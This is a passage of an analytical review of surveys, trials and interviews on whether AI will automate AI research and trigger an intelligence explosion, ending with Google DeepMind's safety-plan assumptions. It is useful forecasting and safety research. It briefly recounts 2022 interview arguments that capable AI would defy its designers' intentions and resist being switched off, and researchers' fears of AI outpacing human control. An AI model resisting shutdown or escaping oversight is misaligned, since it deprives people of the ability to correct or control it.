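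The answers about people's own jobs are harder to interpret, because a plumber who answers 10% and a programmer who answers 80% may hold the same beliefs about AI. *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网), reports that workers in skilled trades, production and transport gave the lowest figures, while people in technology, business and finance gave higher ones. So some of the difference between 28% and 75% reflects people's jobs.

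The survey's most important result for premise 4, which Sina also reports, is that the median staff estimate had AI able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. In 2023, by contrast, Grace and colleagues' respondents from the wider field predicted that their own occupation would be among the last to be automated. Three years of progress probably explain some of the change. The questions also differ, since the staff survey's concerns most of the work and the 2023 survey's concerns the whole job.

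The remaining 5% could matter a great deal. Suppose that developing a model takes 100 weeks of human work, and AI can do 95 weeks of it almost instantly while people still need five weeks for the rest. Development becomes 20 times faster, but no faster than that, however good AI becomes at its share. If the remaining five weeks consist of choosing which problems to pursue, human research taste still limits the speed of development. If AI acquires research taste too, that limit disappears. In both cases, development still has to wait for experiments to run.

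### Agreeing about the present but not the future

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do today but disagreed widely about 2030. Most staff expected US unemployment to be above 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected about 8% or less. In both groups, though, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was about as strong in one group as in the other. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in their experience of AI and probably not in their theories of the labour market.

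Anthropic published a companion study of that experience on the same day, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It reports that by August, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Agents' hours had overtaken employees' only in March, so the ratio grew about sixfold in five months. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that AI use also grew among non-technical employees, who each used it for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026.

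People who have watched rapid change may expect it to continue, even if they agree with everyone else about today's models. Anthropic staff also have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before release. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of both studies, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

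This experience may also mislead employees. Hours of agent activity don't measure the value of the work, and in Anthropic's data, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude, its AI model, waiting for a person to respond. Employees can start more agents than they can supervise. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If human attention already limits what gets done, adding agents may achieve much less than the growth in agent hours suggests.

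Self-selection and self-interest could also explain the difference, and a one-time survey can't separate their effects from those of experience. It would help to survey new employees before they have used any unreleased models and ask them the same questions a year later.

### Turning answers about tasks into economic growth

None of the respondents predicted economic growth of 17.1%. Sacher and colleagues calculated growth from each person's other answers, using an economic model that Anthropic released in September 2026. The survey covers five subjects that affect the result:

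1. *Capability* is the range of work that AI can do.
2. *Adoption* is how much of that work employers actually give to AI.
3. *Autonomy* is how far AI can do the work without a person's involvement.
4. *Time savings* are how much faster the work gets done.
5. *Re-employment* is whether people who lose work to AI find other jobs.

A much simpler calculation than Anthropic's shows how such answers combine. Someone might think that by 2030 AI will be able to do 75% of all work, that employers will use it for half of that, and that it will cut the time needed to a quarter. AI would then be used for 37.5% of work and save three-quarters of the time spent on it, or about 28% of all working time. The economy could therefore produce the same output with 72% of the labour. If everyone whose time this frees found equally productive work, total output would rise by about 39%, adding roughly 8.6 percentage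 points a year to growth over four years.

Someone else might make the same assumptions about adoption and re-employment but think that AI will be able to do 28% of work and will halve the time that work takes. AI would then save 7% of working time and raise output by about 7.5%, adding only 1.8% a year to growth. The first person's estimate of what AI can do is less than three times the second person's, but the extra growth is nearly five times as high because the assumptions multiply.

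Sacher and colleagues ran their model separately for the 1,093 employees and 3,259 US adults who had answered enough of the questions. The median result was 17.1% annual economic growth for employees and 5.4% for the public. Even the public's figure is more than double last year's US growth of 2.2%, and an economy growing at 17.1% a year doubles in about 4.4 years. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) describes the scenarios that Anthropic published with the model. In the most extreme one, the US economy grows from about $31.0 trillion at the start of 2026 to $44.4 trillion at the start of 2030, an average of roughly 9.4% a year. The employees' figure is for 2030 alone, so it could still be consistent with that scenario.

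The 17.1% growth figure, though extraordinary, doesn't show that staff accept premise 5 (explosive gains). The economy can grow very quickly for several years as employers hand more work to AI, even if AI systems never improve their successors at an accelerating rate. Respondents also didn't endorse the figure, which a model calculated from their answers. Someone who expects AI to do 80% of their job might still find 17.1% growth absurd.

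According to Park, beliefs about time savings contribute more than any other factor to the difference in growth between the two groups. This makes the growth figures less reliable, because people often misjudge how much time AI saves them.

### Whether people know how much AI helps them

METR, the organisation that measures models' time horizons, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 that tested how well programmers judge AI's effect on their speed. Sixteen programmers worked on some tasks with AI tools and on others without them. They believed AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. METR (2026) puts the average overestimate at about 40 percentage points, enough that a task that took 20% longer could seem to have taken 20% less time.

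The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is poor evidence of how much today's models help. It is much better evidence that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping. METR ran another trial in late 2025, but says both are difficult to interpret, partly because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Such trials also demand more extra effort from participants as the tools improve, because participants have to do some of their work without AI.

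METR later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately about the speed of their work and its value, because a person can quickly make something that isn't worth much. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data that would once have taken days, but that they would never have bothered to make by hand. The median respondent said that AI tripled their speed. On three questions about value, the median answers were that AI multiplied it by between 1.4 and 2.

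METR suspects that even these estimates of value are too high. Its own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions about value. It could see the finished work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also not be typical, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

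### Why a fourfold gain can shrink

Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports the poll, says that the true gain was probably somewhat lower but that the overall claim is plausible. The question covered only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on even without AI. This should exclude low-value extras such as data displays, although METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys may count them anyway.

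Respondents may also err by thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 on coding and 20 on meetings, reading and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding four times faster, it takes five hours. The same week's work then takes 25 hours, and the researcher is 1.6 times as productive overall. Even if the coding took no time, they would only be twice as productive.

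| Share of work that AI makes four times faster | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times |
| 100% | 4 times |

The part of the job that AI doesn't speed up may also grow. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meetings have also increased by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

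When researchers become more productive, a lab's research speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Whitfill and Wu describe an intermediate case in which computing power has a weight of 0.25 in producing research. In that case, if computing power stays fixed, making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes research only about 1.4 times faster (1.6 to the power 0.75), and a true fourfold gain makes it about 2.8 times faster. The 130 answers are therefore compatible with anything from a modest to a large acceleration of AI research.

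Anthropic has also asked staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. This tests premise 4 better than a question about output does, because a replacement has to do the whole job, including the parts that a human colleague would otherwise take over. But the surveys in the system cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so one person changing their answer would move the result by more than five percentage points.

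### The staff and labs that surveys miss

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published comparable surveys of their staff. Anthropic employees' views may not be typical of staff at the other labs, because the company writes openly about the possibility of recursive self-improvement and this may attract applicants who already expect it.

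Employees may also hesitate to tell their employer that its product doesn't help them much. One employee described an "eternal pressure" at Anthropic to work fast and to use Claude for every task. The first item on an earlier staff survey, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. Employees who are sceptical of AI's abilities may be less candid under those conditions, or may not respond.

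Earlier surveys were much smaller and concentrated on risk. In May 2021, 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk, some of them at OpenAI, estimated how likely AI was to make the future drastically worse than it could have been. None listed DeepMind as their employer, and neither of the two questions concerned capability. Conjecture (2023), an AI safety start-up in London, surveyed its own staff in April 2023 and got 23 responses. The 18 people who gave a date for AGI mostly chose 2030 or 2035. The question was based on one from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the prediction at the time was 2031, and Conjecture thinks this probably influenced them. The median respondent gave a 70% chance that people's inability to control AI would lead to human extinction or similar disempowerment. Conjecture is not a frontier lab, but its survey shows how far an organisation's staff can differ from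 the wider field, where the median answer to similar questions is about 5%.

No published survey seems to have asked lab staff about all six premises. Anthropic's employees have given fairly direct answers on premise 4 and partial ones on premise 1. Their views on whether each round of AI improvement would come faster than the last, or whether superior intelligence would bring decisive power, are largely unmeasured. METR recommends that AI companies define their questions more carefully and ask managers how much AI increases the value of their employees' work, since managers may judge this more accurately than employees do. It would also like to see a similar survey inside the major AI companies, so that labs can be compared on the same questions.

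## Interviews about automated AI research and explosive progress

The most detailed evidence of what AI researchers think about an intelligence explosion comes from 25 interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several universities were asked whether AI will automate AI research and what would follow if it did. Interviewers can ask respondents what they meant, which a survey can't do, and this matters because an intelligence explosion is hard to define. The answers relate mainly to premise 4 (automated AI research) and premise 5 (explosive gains), and to some extent to premise 2 (present methods can get there).

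### Who took part and how the study worked

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them (14%) in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven were research scientists at frontier labs, and four others had worked at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The other five were two researchers at large technology companies, a start-up founder and two people at nonprofits.

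Seven of the participants had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from workshops at two machine-learning conferences, on topics such as self-improving models. The remaining ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and through professional contacts, some of them made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewers asked for the names of people who might disagree, which probably added some variety. But most participants had already thought about the subject, so the counts below describe only these 25 people and can't be used to estimate percentages of all developers.

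Only Field coded the transcripts for themes, so nobody tested whether a second coder would reach the same results. The team used Claude to sort participants into categories for the charts that compare groups. Their published example prompt includes each participant's type of organisation along with the transcript. If the prompt identifies a participant as working at a frontier lab, Claude may classify an ambiguous answer as the view expected from a lab. This could have exaggerated the difference between labs and academia, which is one of the paper's main findings. Repeating the classification without the affiliations would be an easy way to check.

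The definitions also affect what the answers mean. Participants heard that automated AI research includes any system "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". That is much weaker than premise 4, and coding assistants arguably met it already. The definition of an intelligence explosion describes AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". But in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, whereas premise 5 is that each round takes less time than the last. A participant who expected steady doublings could reasonably have answered either way.

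### From coding help to autonomous research

Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One frontier lab researcher thought the first step accounted for most of the progress, because a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. A professor predicted that people would eventually become the bottleneck, and that companies would then try to remove them "by all means".

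Twenty of the 25 participants ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which 18 participants gave in some form, was that it would make other dangers worse. Seventeen worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The ranking mostly shows that participants thought the scenario was worth preparing for, rather than how likely they thought it was.

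Almost all of the 25 participants also accepted that recursive self-improvement is possible, although the exact number is unclear. Field and colleagues write in a passage about constraints that "all but one" participant acknowledged the possibility of autonomous improvement, but in a later passage about risk they write that two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement. The two passages may apply slightly different tests. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay about the same interviews, Field (2026) goes further and writes that the researchers "do not disagree" about whether it is possible. On any of these counts, at least 23 participants did not clearly reject the possibility, but accepting that something is possible in principle is the weakest form of acceptance.

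Participants disagreed much more about whether today's methods will lead to AI that can match the work of human AI researchers. Most of the current lab researchers saw a clear path through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only new concepts could overcome. Former lab researchers had mixed views, while participants from nonprofits and other companies mostly expected major obstacles. Of the 21 people who addressed the question clearly, Field counts 12 who expected scaling trends to continue until AI reached that level.

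That is 57% in a sample with many lab staff, a far more optimistic result than the AAAI survey's. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since matching AI researchers is a narrower achievement than general intelligence and might come sooner.

Affiliation was only a rough guide to opinion. A professor gave one of the most confident descriptions of the clear path. The professor saw improving a model as an enormous search through the many choices researchers make about how to build, train and run it. An AI system with enough computing power could try different choices, keep the ones that worked and start again. The professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work in this way. A PhD student in the same study disagreed, arguing that such a search depends on being able to recognise a good result.

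### Having ideas and carrying them out

Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, much as Toner and her colleagues distinguish scientific from engineering tasks. Both optimists and sceptics often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Many described the missing ability as creativity or research taste.

The PhD student gave the fullest version of the argument. The student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a small minority are extremely valuable. Machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical of their training data, and the valuable ideas are by definition atypical. Training a model to recognise them is also difficult, because even experts with decades of experience can't reliably identify them in advance, so there are no reliable labels to train on. Two other participants also thought the difficulty was in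 checking ideas, since AI could easily produce huge numbers of them but would struggle to discard the bad ones.

Earlier interviews show why this matters so much for premise 4. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers on behalf of Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends. Three were current or recent employees of large industry labs. Six participants said that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that this work took relatively little time. All eight said that engineering and debugging were time-consuming. AI could therefore take over the tasks that fill most of a researcher's hours while people still did the planning and decided which projects were worth doing.

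Owen asked participants what would happen over the next five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their current work. Four expected AI assistants to become more helpful but to take over few tasks completely, and two expected little effect on research. All eight thought automation would mainly affect implementation, such as coding and debugging.

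Even when Owen asked the two pessimists to suppose that AI could pass specific tests of coding and debugging, they doubted that it would speed up their work much, so they may not have expected weaker AI than the others did. One explained that by writing the code for a new kind of experiment, a researcher learns which decisions went into it and therefore where to look when something goes wrong. Another participant said that if an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher has to work out whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. On this view, automating the coding would save less time than researchers now spend on it, because implementing ideas is part of developing them.

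One of the pessimists also thought everything depended on whether AI assists researchers or replaces them. An AI assistant might make a researcher 20% to 50% more productive, an estimate the participant considered optimistic. An AI that replaces the researcher removes this limit, because a lab could run as many copies of it as its computers allow.

Whether a shortage of research taste would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that are all necessary, so that doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. In this model, better AI gets more research out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do.

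A simplified case shows why the second effect matters so much. Suppose AI does its share of the tasks almost instantly, so that people's remaining share sets the pace, and that r, the returns to research effort, is 1.2. If each doubling of AI's level halves the human share, research goes twice as fast after each doubling, and the next doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If each doubling cuts the human share by only a fifth, research speeds up by 25%, and the next doubling takes about 43% longer. So research taste can prevent an explosion even if machines acquire it, as long as they acquire it slowly.

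There is little evidence about how fast that would happen. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will likely stay hard to automate. They cite a study in which AI models sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. This weakens the claim that models can't judge ideas at all, but ideas that change the direction of a whole field are harder to judge, because there are few examples to learn from and it may take years to find out whether they succeed. The other half of the distinction has changed a great deal since these interviews, and AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

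### Computing power and data

Participants in the 2025 interviews mentioned computing power more often than any other constraint. It came up in 11 interviews, and limits on data came up in five. Some participants saw scarce computing power as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others thought physical limits could block explosive growth.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) explores this constraint with a thought experiment. In March 2024, Jared Leibowich and colleagues asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which would give the company 900 times as much mental labour. The copies would run on their own computers, but computing power for experiments and training would grow only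 at its usual rate. The interviewees estimated how long the company would take to make a given amount of ordinary progress.

| Researcher | Amount of ordinary progress | Time needed with 900 times the labour | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 times |
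| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

Forethought summarises these answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, and stresses how uncertain the researchers were. Most of them said the main limit was the time and computing power that experiments need. One said that experiments were already waiting for computers, so extra thinking would not help enormously.

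The estimates vary so much mainly because the researchers disagreed about how much of today's research effort is wasted. Researcher 5 thought eliminating all bugs would make experiments 5% faster, while researcher 3 thought it would make them two to five times faster. Researcher 3 estimated that dividing computers and staff more sensibly between teams would bring a gain of 10 to 100 times, researcher 5 estimated 5%, and researcher 4 said that it "doesn't matter very much".

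They also disagreed about how much better anyone could be at choosing experiments. One researcher argued that many people are already good at this and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could become. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI researchers might gain a lot by running more of the best ones. Better research taste can therefore partly make up for limited computing power, because a lab with better judgment learns more from the same computers.

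Small experiments are another possible way around the shortage. They cost little, and the time people spend writing code often limits how many a lab can run, so automated researchers could run far more. But some techniques work only on large models. One example from the interviews is training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which works with GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and think better methods are plausible. The two models Whitfill and Wu fitted to company data also differ in whether labs can avoid frontier-scale experiments.

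In the returns model, if computing power has a fixed weight in producing research, all five researchers' estimates imply a large jump in the pace of progress followed by a slowdown. Progress keeps accelerating only if 900 times as much labour makes research more than 900^(1/r) times faster. This threshold is about 36 times for an r of 1.9 and about 290 times for an r of 1.2, the top and bottom of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues report. The highest answer from any of the five researchers was 20 times.

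This is only a rough test. The researchers were estimating AI progress as a whole, which comes partly from larger computers that the thought experiment's extra labour can't deliver sooner, so they may have expected algorithms alone to improve faster than their answers suggest. The imaginary copies also never become more capable than the employees they replace, so the thought experiment leaves out much of the feedback that premise 5 depends on. Even so, citing the "2 to 20 times" figure as support for an intelligence explosion reads too much into it. The figure describes what might follow from fully automating research, which is a consequence of premise 4.

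Other estimates suggest that computing power could be decisive. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case in which computing power has a weight of about two-thirds. That cuts the effective returns to about a third, so even an r of 1.9 would fall to roughly 0.6. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much progress each team makes. A lab could run that experiment today, and the results would be more informative than another round of interviews.

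The argument about data is less clear-cut. One frontier lab researcher in the 2025 interviews said that data "determines the ceiling" of self-improvement. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. But in mathematics and coding, models now also learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded.

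Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a disagreement about how far this approach can go. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of a company that makes training data for automating software engineering, thinks AI has to observe much of the real world's detail because it can't work it out by reasoning. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies that AI research is a special case because the most relevant data are examples of how people do that research, which the labs produce themselves.

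Both could be right, because AI systems might improve quickly at AI research, where they can test their changes, but slowly in biology or robotics, where each test takes weeks and requires equipment. That outcome would support premise 5 for software and count against premise 6 (decisive power).

### Thresholds and gradual change

One frontier lab researcher in the study by Field and colleagues argued that self-improvement has a "bootstrapping level", a point at which AI no longer needs people to keep improving. To reach it, a model has to be able to evaluate and rank its own answers. Until recently, the researcher said, models couldn't do this. Once they can, labs will no longer need people to judge the results, and human time will stop limiting progress.

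This is a good argument that the pace could change suddenly, but it doesn't show that progress would then keep accelerating. Once research no longer needs people, research effort can grow as fast as AI does, but whether each improvement arrives sooner than the last still depends on r. If r is below 1, crossing the threshold produces a burst of progress that gradually fades.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that progress might fade because methods of feedback and evaluation may not improve quickly enough to keep up. A model that can rank solutions to a coding problem may be unable to rank research programmes whose value becomes clear only after several years. In that case, a lab would have to cross the bootstrapping threshold again for each harder kind of problem, and human time would again limit progress between crossings.

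Sceptics in the interviews had a different threshold in mind, arguing that AI systems would need a fundamental breakthrough to escape "local optima", which are designs that no small change can improve even though much better designs exist. The returns condition helps explain this worry, because r could be well above 1 while researchers are refining the present approach and fall sharply once they have exhausted it. Estimates of r rely on historical data from a period when deep learning was improving quickly, and those data can't show how much improvement is left.

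Another frontier lab researcher objected to the idea of a threshold, saying that the change looks "much more gradual" and resembles an increase in the supply of labour. The researcher complained that people talk as if self-improvement isn't happening today but will suddenly work one day. Similarly, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that recursive self-improvement, in the broadest sense, "is a present phenomenon".

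Gradual change is compatible with premise 5, since accelerating progress can take years to become fast. A gradual start would give more warning. If the labs published the relevant figures, a government could watch the pace of research rise for years before it became unmanageable.

In 16 of the 25 transcripts, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Field describes them as sceptical about the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement, meaning that they questioned whether improvements would compound. The count can include partial doubts, because after asking whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, the interviewers asked directly, "Are you skeptical of parts?" A researcher who thought scarce computing power would delay an explosion by two years could be counted alongside one who thought it would prevent an explosion completely.

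### How researchers responded to the arguments in 2022

A much larger set of interviews, from before the release of ChatGPT, shows that many researchers' opinions were unsettled. *Interviews* collects 97 conversations that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held with AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates selected 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. The emailed invitations didn't mention AI safety, but very few people replied, which Gates says skewed the sample towards friendly people.

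Gates presented the case for concern one step at a time. After briefly describing progress since 2012, Gates asked researchers whether AI would ever be able to do all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. This was the only step about capability. Gates then presented the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and then the argument that such systems would have reason to stop people from switching them off.

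Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point that AI of this kind would arrive, although many expected it to take more than 50 years. Thirty said at some point that it would never arrive, including nine who also estimated in the same conversation when it would. The most common reason for saying "never" was that the researcher couldn't see it happening based on current progress, which is a doubt about premise 2.

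Responses to the argument about designers' intentions were just as mixed. Of the 97 interviewees, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 16 did both. Those who accepted the argument were quite likely to expect very capable AI, but many who expected such AI still rejected the argument.

When Gates's team contacted participants again five or six months later, about half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is a reason for caution about interview evidence in general, because a researcher who is thinking about a question for the first time may form an opinion during the conversation, partly in response to how the interviewer presents the argument.

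The same problem probably affects comparisons between labs and universities. All the frontier lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that people at work regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and that their companies encouraged this. Academics often said they had given the subject little thought. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be between people with settled views and people without them.

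### Why labs and universities disagree

Participants had their own theories about the divide, and a former lab researcher stressed first-hand experience. People inside the labs remember what models could do two and four years ago, and which objections turned out to be wrong. This is a sensible reason to trust present methods but a weaker reason to accept premise 5, because several years of rapid and fairly steady progress don't show whether progress is about to accelerate.

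Outsiders also have difficulty judging what lab staff have seen. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses METR's recent assessment of how much AI has accelerated progress at Anthropic. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. This information gap may widen. Of the 20 participants who told Field and colleagues what labs would do with models capable of AI research, half expected the labs to keep them for internal use.

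Self-selection could produce the same pattern even if nobody learned anything at a lab. Some participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for frontier labs, where salaries and research budgets are also much larger. The four former lab researchers had mixed views on the path to automated research, but their views can't settle whether self-selection explains the pattern. People may become more sceptical after leaving a lab, or leave because they are sceptical, and four people are too few to show which is more common.

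Professional culture can either discourage or encourage talk of an intelligence explosion. A professor said scepticism is part of academic life, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. A PhD student said academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk being taken for "a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought academics might worry about losing funding. At the labs, by contrast, managers raise the subject themselves.

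In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the competitive culture of the labs and of San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI. He writes that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious about the pace of progress a year earlier, and that working alongside thousands of AI agents has made them more so. If he is right, culture and first-hand experience are compatible explanations for their concern, because the culture shapes what people conclude from the experience. His argument also applies to universities, where an academic who expects hype may dismiss an impressive new model.

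Sceptics tend to favour commercial incentives as the explanation. Labs depend on investors, who are attracted to a company that may soon automate its own research. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic made its claims about self-improvement in the same year as its stock-market listing, for which it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These incentives are a good reason to be careful with public statements, but they explain the interviews less well, because the participants were anonymous and no investor was listening. Field came away thinking that leading researchers often sincerely believe recursively improving AI is a few years away. Money could still influence them, since people more readily believe things that make their work important and their shares valuable.

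Better evidence could separate these explanations. To test the effect of experience, a lab could lend an unreleased model to a randomly chosen half of a group of academic volunteers and compare the two halves' forecasts six months later. Comparing Google DeepMind's staff in London and California would be a rough test of culture, because they work with similar models in different surroundings. If the Californians are much more confident, experience alone can't be the reason. To test for self-selection, researchers could compare the forecasts of people who accept a job at a frontier lab with those of people who turn one down, before either group has seen anything confidential.

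If commercial incentives influence what lab employees say in public, the same people should make different predictions in confidence. Predictions about specific events within the next year or two would be the most useful, since they would also show whether lab staff know something that academics don't. If the staff's confidence comes from better information, their forecasts should be more accurate than academics' forecasts, but if it comes mainly from culture or money, they should be wrong more often, usually by expecting too much too soon.

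## What companies assume in their safety plans and research reports

A company's published plans for dangerous AI show some of its decisions about which abilities to prepare for. These documents usually represent the company's position better than an interview with one employee.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Most safety plans leave their assumptions about the technology implicit, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) devotes a chapter to its five assumptions about how AI will develop. Its thirty authors include Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

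| Assumption | Meaning | Related premise |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continues | Learning and search, with more computing power and better algorithms, remain the main route to more capable AI. | 2 (present methods) |
| No human ceiling | AI does not stop improving when it matches the best people. | 1 (no ceiling) |
| Uncertain timelines | Very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, or much later. | The date for premise 2 |
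| Accelerating improvement | Automated research could start a loop in which progress keeps speeding up. | 4 and 5 (automated research, explosive gains) |
| Approximate continuity | Ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. | A limit on premise 5 |

The case for the current paradigm rests mostly on growth in inputs. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and the amount a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. Together, these trends are equivalent to an elevenfold increase in computing power every year. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis that found supplies of electricity, chips and data could support a training run in 2030 about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. They add that no rival method has comparable results, money or trained staff behind it.

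The weakest step is the one from inputs to abilities. Shah and colleagues say it would be surprising if more computing power and better algorithms stopped producing more capable AI, but they are extending a past trend without explaining why it should hold. They also define the paradigm very broadly, including new algorithms, extra computation while a model works on an answer, and the software tools a model can use. Their examples of alternatives are systems that barely learn and computer emulations of human brains. Many of the AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI could accept an assumption this broad.

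Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep advancing within the current paradigm, partly for convenience, since it is hard to design safeguards without some idea of how developers will build the AI. If progress stalls, their safeguards will matter less, but there will also be less danger. If a new paradigm takes over, they will have to rethink the plan.

For premise 1, Shah and colleagues start with tasks where AI is already far ahead of humans. The best chess program in 2024 had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which implies an expected score of about 99% against the strongest player in history. They also expect superhuman ability to spread to more tasks, because AI systems are becoming more general. Finally, they looked for a principled reason why AI would stop improving at human level and found none, although they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". The chess example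 is less persuasive for scientific research, because a chess program can learn from millions of games with a clear result, whereas even experts struggle to recognise a valuable research idea in advance.

Shah and colleagues argue that timelines are uncertain, not that they are short, and conclude that safeguards should be ready to use at any time. Published forecasts disagree by decades, and one analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked no different from other people's.

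Shah and colleagues base their argument for accelerating improvement on r, the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers. The estimate with the best data comes from computer chess and is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. In fields such as computer vision, the median estimates are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the need for experiments, which biases its growth estimates upward, and holds the supply of computers fixed, which biases them downward. They conclude that acceleration is "plausible" and give no probability. They also cite the surveys by Grace's team, so what looks like the lab's own judgment partly repeats the opinion of the wider field.

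Long-horizon planning and decisive power (premises 3 and 6) aren't on the list. Shah and colleagues rely on planning indirectly, since they say the risks they care most about depend on AI carrying out complex plans reliably. They don't need premise 6, because an AI system could seriously harm humanity by helping someone attack critical infrastructure, without winning power for itself. Their plan is for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave superintelligence to later research because, they say, nobody yet knows which abilities it would have. Google DeepMind therefore takes premise 1 seriously, but its plan covers only systems moderately beyond human ability.

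### Why continuous progress can still be fast

Approximate continuity is compatible with fast progress, because it concerns how ability responds to inputs, not how quickly ability grows over time. For example, a capability score might rise by 10 points each time total research effort doubles. If AI does more and more of the research, each doubling, and so each 10-point gain, might take half as long as the one before.

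| Total research effort | Capability score | Months for this doubling | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 4 times | 20 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 8 times | 30 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 16 times | 40 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

The score rises by the same 10 points with each doubling of research effort, but it rises as much in the last six weeks as it did in the first year. Shah and colleagues accept that AI systems that do expert-level research might well cause a sudden leap over calendar time. They rule out only a leap out of proportion to the inputs, such as a single step from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete.

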